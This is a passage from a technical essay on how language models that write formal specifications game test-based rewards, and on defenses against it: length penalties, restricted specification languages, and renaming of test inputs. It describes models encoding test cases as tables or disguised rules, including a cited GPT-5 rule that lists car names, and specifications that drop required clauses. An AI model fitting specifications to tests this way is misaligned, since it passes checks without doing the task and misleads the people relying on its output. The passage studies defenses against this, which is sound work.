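### Limits on length

A table grows with the number of tested inputs, while a general property stays the same length. A penalty for long specifications could therefore discourage tables, but only if there are enough tests. We can compare their lengths by counting each name, number, operator and punctuation mark as one token, though a language model's tokens would give somewhat different figures. In Dafny, the row for an array with k elements takes 2k + 11 tokens.

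| Postcondition for the largest element | Tokens |
|---|---|
| General property | 36 |
| Open table for [9,2] and [7] | 28 |
| Open table for all three known arrays | 49 |
| Table of lengths for all three known arrays | 30 |
| Open table for ten arrays of five elements | 210 |

A length penalty favors the open table when there are two inputs. When there are three, the general property is shorter than the open table, but the table of lengths is shorter than both, so the penalty favors the table of lengths.

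Harder problems need many more tests before a length penalty favors the general postcondition. For the problem of counting special subsequences, an open table for the three test inputs takes 57 tokens, while the general postcondition and its helper definition take about 150. If each tested list has five numbers, the table becomes longer at eight inputs. The executable version of the general postcondition adds about 220 tokens, and if the penalty counts those too, the table becomes longer only at 19 inputs. With three inputs per problem, as in Wang and colleagues' training data, a length penalty would encourage copying the test cases into the specification.

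Longer inputs also make tables use more tokens. A single row for a list of 128 numbers takes 265 tokens, more than the general postcondition. The model could shorten the row by identifying the list by its length, but the row would then be false for other lists of that length, and a proof against a trusted program would expose this. Length limits therefore work better when combined with proofs, which rule out many of the short versions of a table.

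A length penalty also rewards leaving out necessary clauses. For example, dropping the requirement that m is an element of the array saves 18 tokens. The tests therefore have to catch the omission, and the penalty has to be small compared with the reward lost by failing a test.

### Limits on language

Another approach restricts what a specification can express. An early example is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced in the late 1990s. It records the values of a program's variables during test runs, compares them with a fixed set of property templates, and reports the properties that held every time. One template, "one of", covers variables that took only a few values. For the three arrays in the known tests, Daikon could report that the result is one of 5, 7 and 9. This is true of the test runs but useless as a description of the method, and Daikon can produce it without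 any reward for passing tests.

Daikon also has a statistical filter for properties that may have held by chance. Suppose a variable takes values across a range of r whole numbers that includes 0, but is never 0 in s observations. If every value in the range were equally likely, this would happen by chance with probability

(1 − 1/r)ˢ

Daikon reports the property only if the probability that it held by chance is low enough. For a range of ten numbers, that probability is 12% after 20 observations and 0.5% after 50. The same reasoning counts against a row in a table, because only one observation supports it, while every test supports a general property.

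*Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) studies the effect of giving a synthesis tool a larger language to choose from. Each tool receives a logical specification and a grammar that defines the expressions it may use. The tool proposes an expression that fits the examples it has seen. A verifier then either proves the expression correct or returns a counterexample, which the tool adds to its examples before trying again.

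Padhi and colleagues define the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Suppose the task is to return the larger of two bits, and the examples are (1,0) → 1 and (0,1) → 1. If the grammar contains only x, y, "x and y" and "x or y", only "x or y" fits. If the grammar can express all 16 functions of two bits, four fit and three of those are wrong. Adding expressions to a grammar can never reduce this number. They also prove that with a grammar that can express every function on a finite set of inputs, any such tool will face some problem that it can solve only after seeing an example for every input. A specification language that allows arbitrary tables has this kind of expressive power.

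The researchers ran five tools to find loop invariants in 180 problems, using six grammars of increasing size. With larger grammars, every tool failed on some problems that it could solve with a smaller one. One tool, CVC4, failed on 21 such problems when the researchers let it multiply variables by constants. On one problem, another tool needed 19 rounds with a grammar of simple comparisons and 88 with full integer arithmetic. Overfitting was only part of the reason that larger grammars were slower. The number of rounds rose in 27% of the cases where this second tool slowed down, but stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that the larger search space caused the slowdown in those cases.

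As a remedy, the researchers run copies of a tool with different grammars in parallel and take the first solution, which reduced failures for all five tools. For specifications, one could similarly ask the model first for a postcondition without constants from the tests, and allow those constants only if that fails. Nobody appears to have tried this as a defense against test-fitting.

Restricting the language of specifications faces two obstacles. First, in Padhi and colleagues' setting, a verifier rejects every wrong candidate, so overfitting wastes time but doesn't produce a wrong final answer. When a model translates a request into a specification, no verifier can check the result against the user's intent. Second, the language needed for a correct answer may also allow a disguised table. A language that can express n² by multiplying variables can also express n² + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3), which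 equals n² only when n is 1, 2 or 3. Banning large tables would also exclude a correct price list.

### Renaming the inputs

The stricter verifier described earlier, which renames trains and cars but keeps their other properties, avoids the problem of recognizing a table by its appearance. Helff and colleagues call the method isomorphic perturbation testing. It catches lists that a text search might miss. GPT-5-mini produced obvious lists of eastbound trains, but GPT-5 produced a list in the form of a general rule:

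```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ... ; has_car(T,car10_1).
```

The semicolons mean "or", so a train goes east if it has any of the named cars. The rule contains no train names, but it fails after renaming because the car names no longer exist.

Some specifications allow a similar test. When the task is to find the elements that two arrays share, all that matters about the numbers is which ones are equal. A tester could therefore replace every 4 with 1, every 5 with 9, and so on, in both the inputs and outputs. The arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] might become [8,1,9,2] and [9,3,1,6], and the correct output [4,5] would become [1,9]. A general specification accepts the new output, while a closed table for the original arrays rejects it.

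An open table also accepts [1,9], since it has no row for the new arrays. To expose it, the tester has to rename the wrong outputs as well. The incomplete answer [4] becomes [1], which a correct specification rejects and the open table accepts. Wrong outputs that make good tests are hard to produce, and renaming lets the tester reuse them on inputs the model hasn't seen, without needing a trusted program to compute new answers.

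The tester must know which changes to a test case keep its output correct. If the task is to find the largest element of an array, the new numbers must keep the same order, so adding 1 to every element and to the output works, but an arbitrary replacement doesn't. If the task is to remove the element at a given index, the tester can rename the elements but not the index. Primality has no useful renaming, because changing a number can change whether it is prime. The new input must also satisfy the precondition, which rules out most replacements when a list may contain only 0, 1 and 2.

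Someone would therefore have to define the allowed changes for each task, or ask a language model to propose them. A mistake would create wrong tests that penalize correct specifications. If a trusted program is available, running it on the original and changed inputs can reveal many of these mistakes, but the program could label entirely new inputs anyway.

Testing on new inputs also catches more encoded test cases than renaming does. A model could list each eastbound train by the colors and lengths of all its cars instead of by its name. This list would still work after renaming because those properties don't change, but it would fail on a new train with a different combination of cars. Renaming is therefore most useful for tasks that have a few trusted examples but no trusted program.
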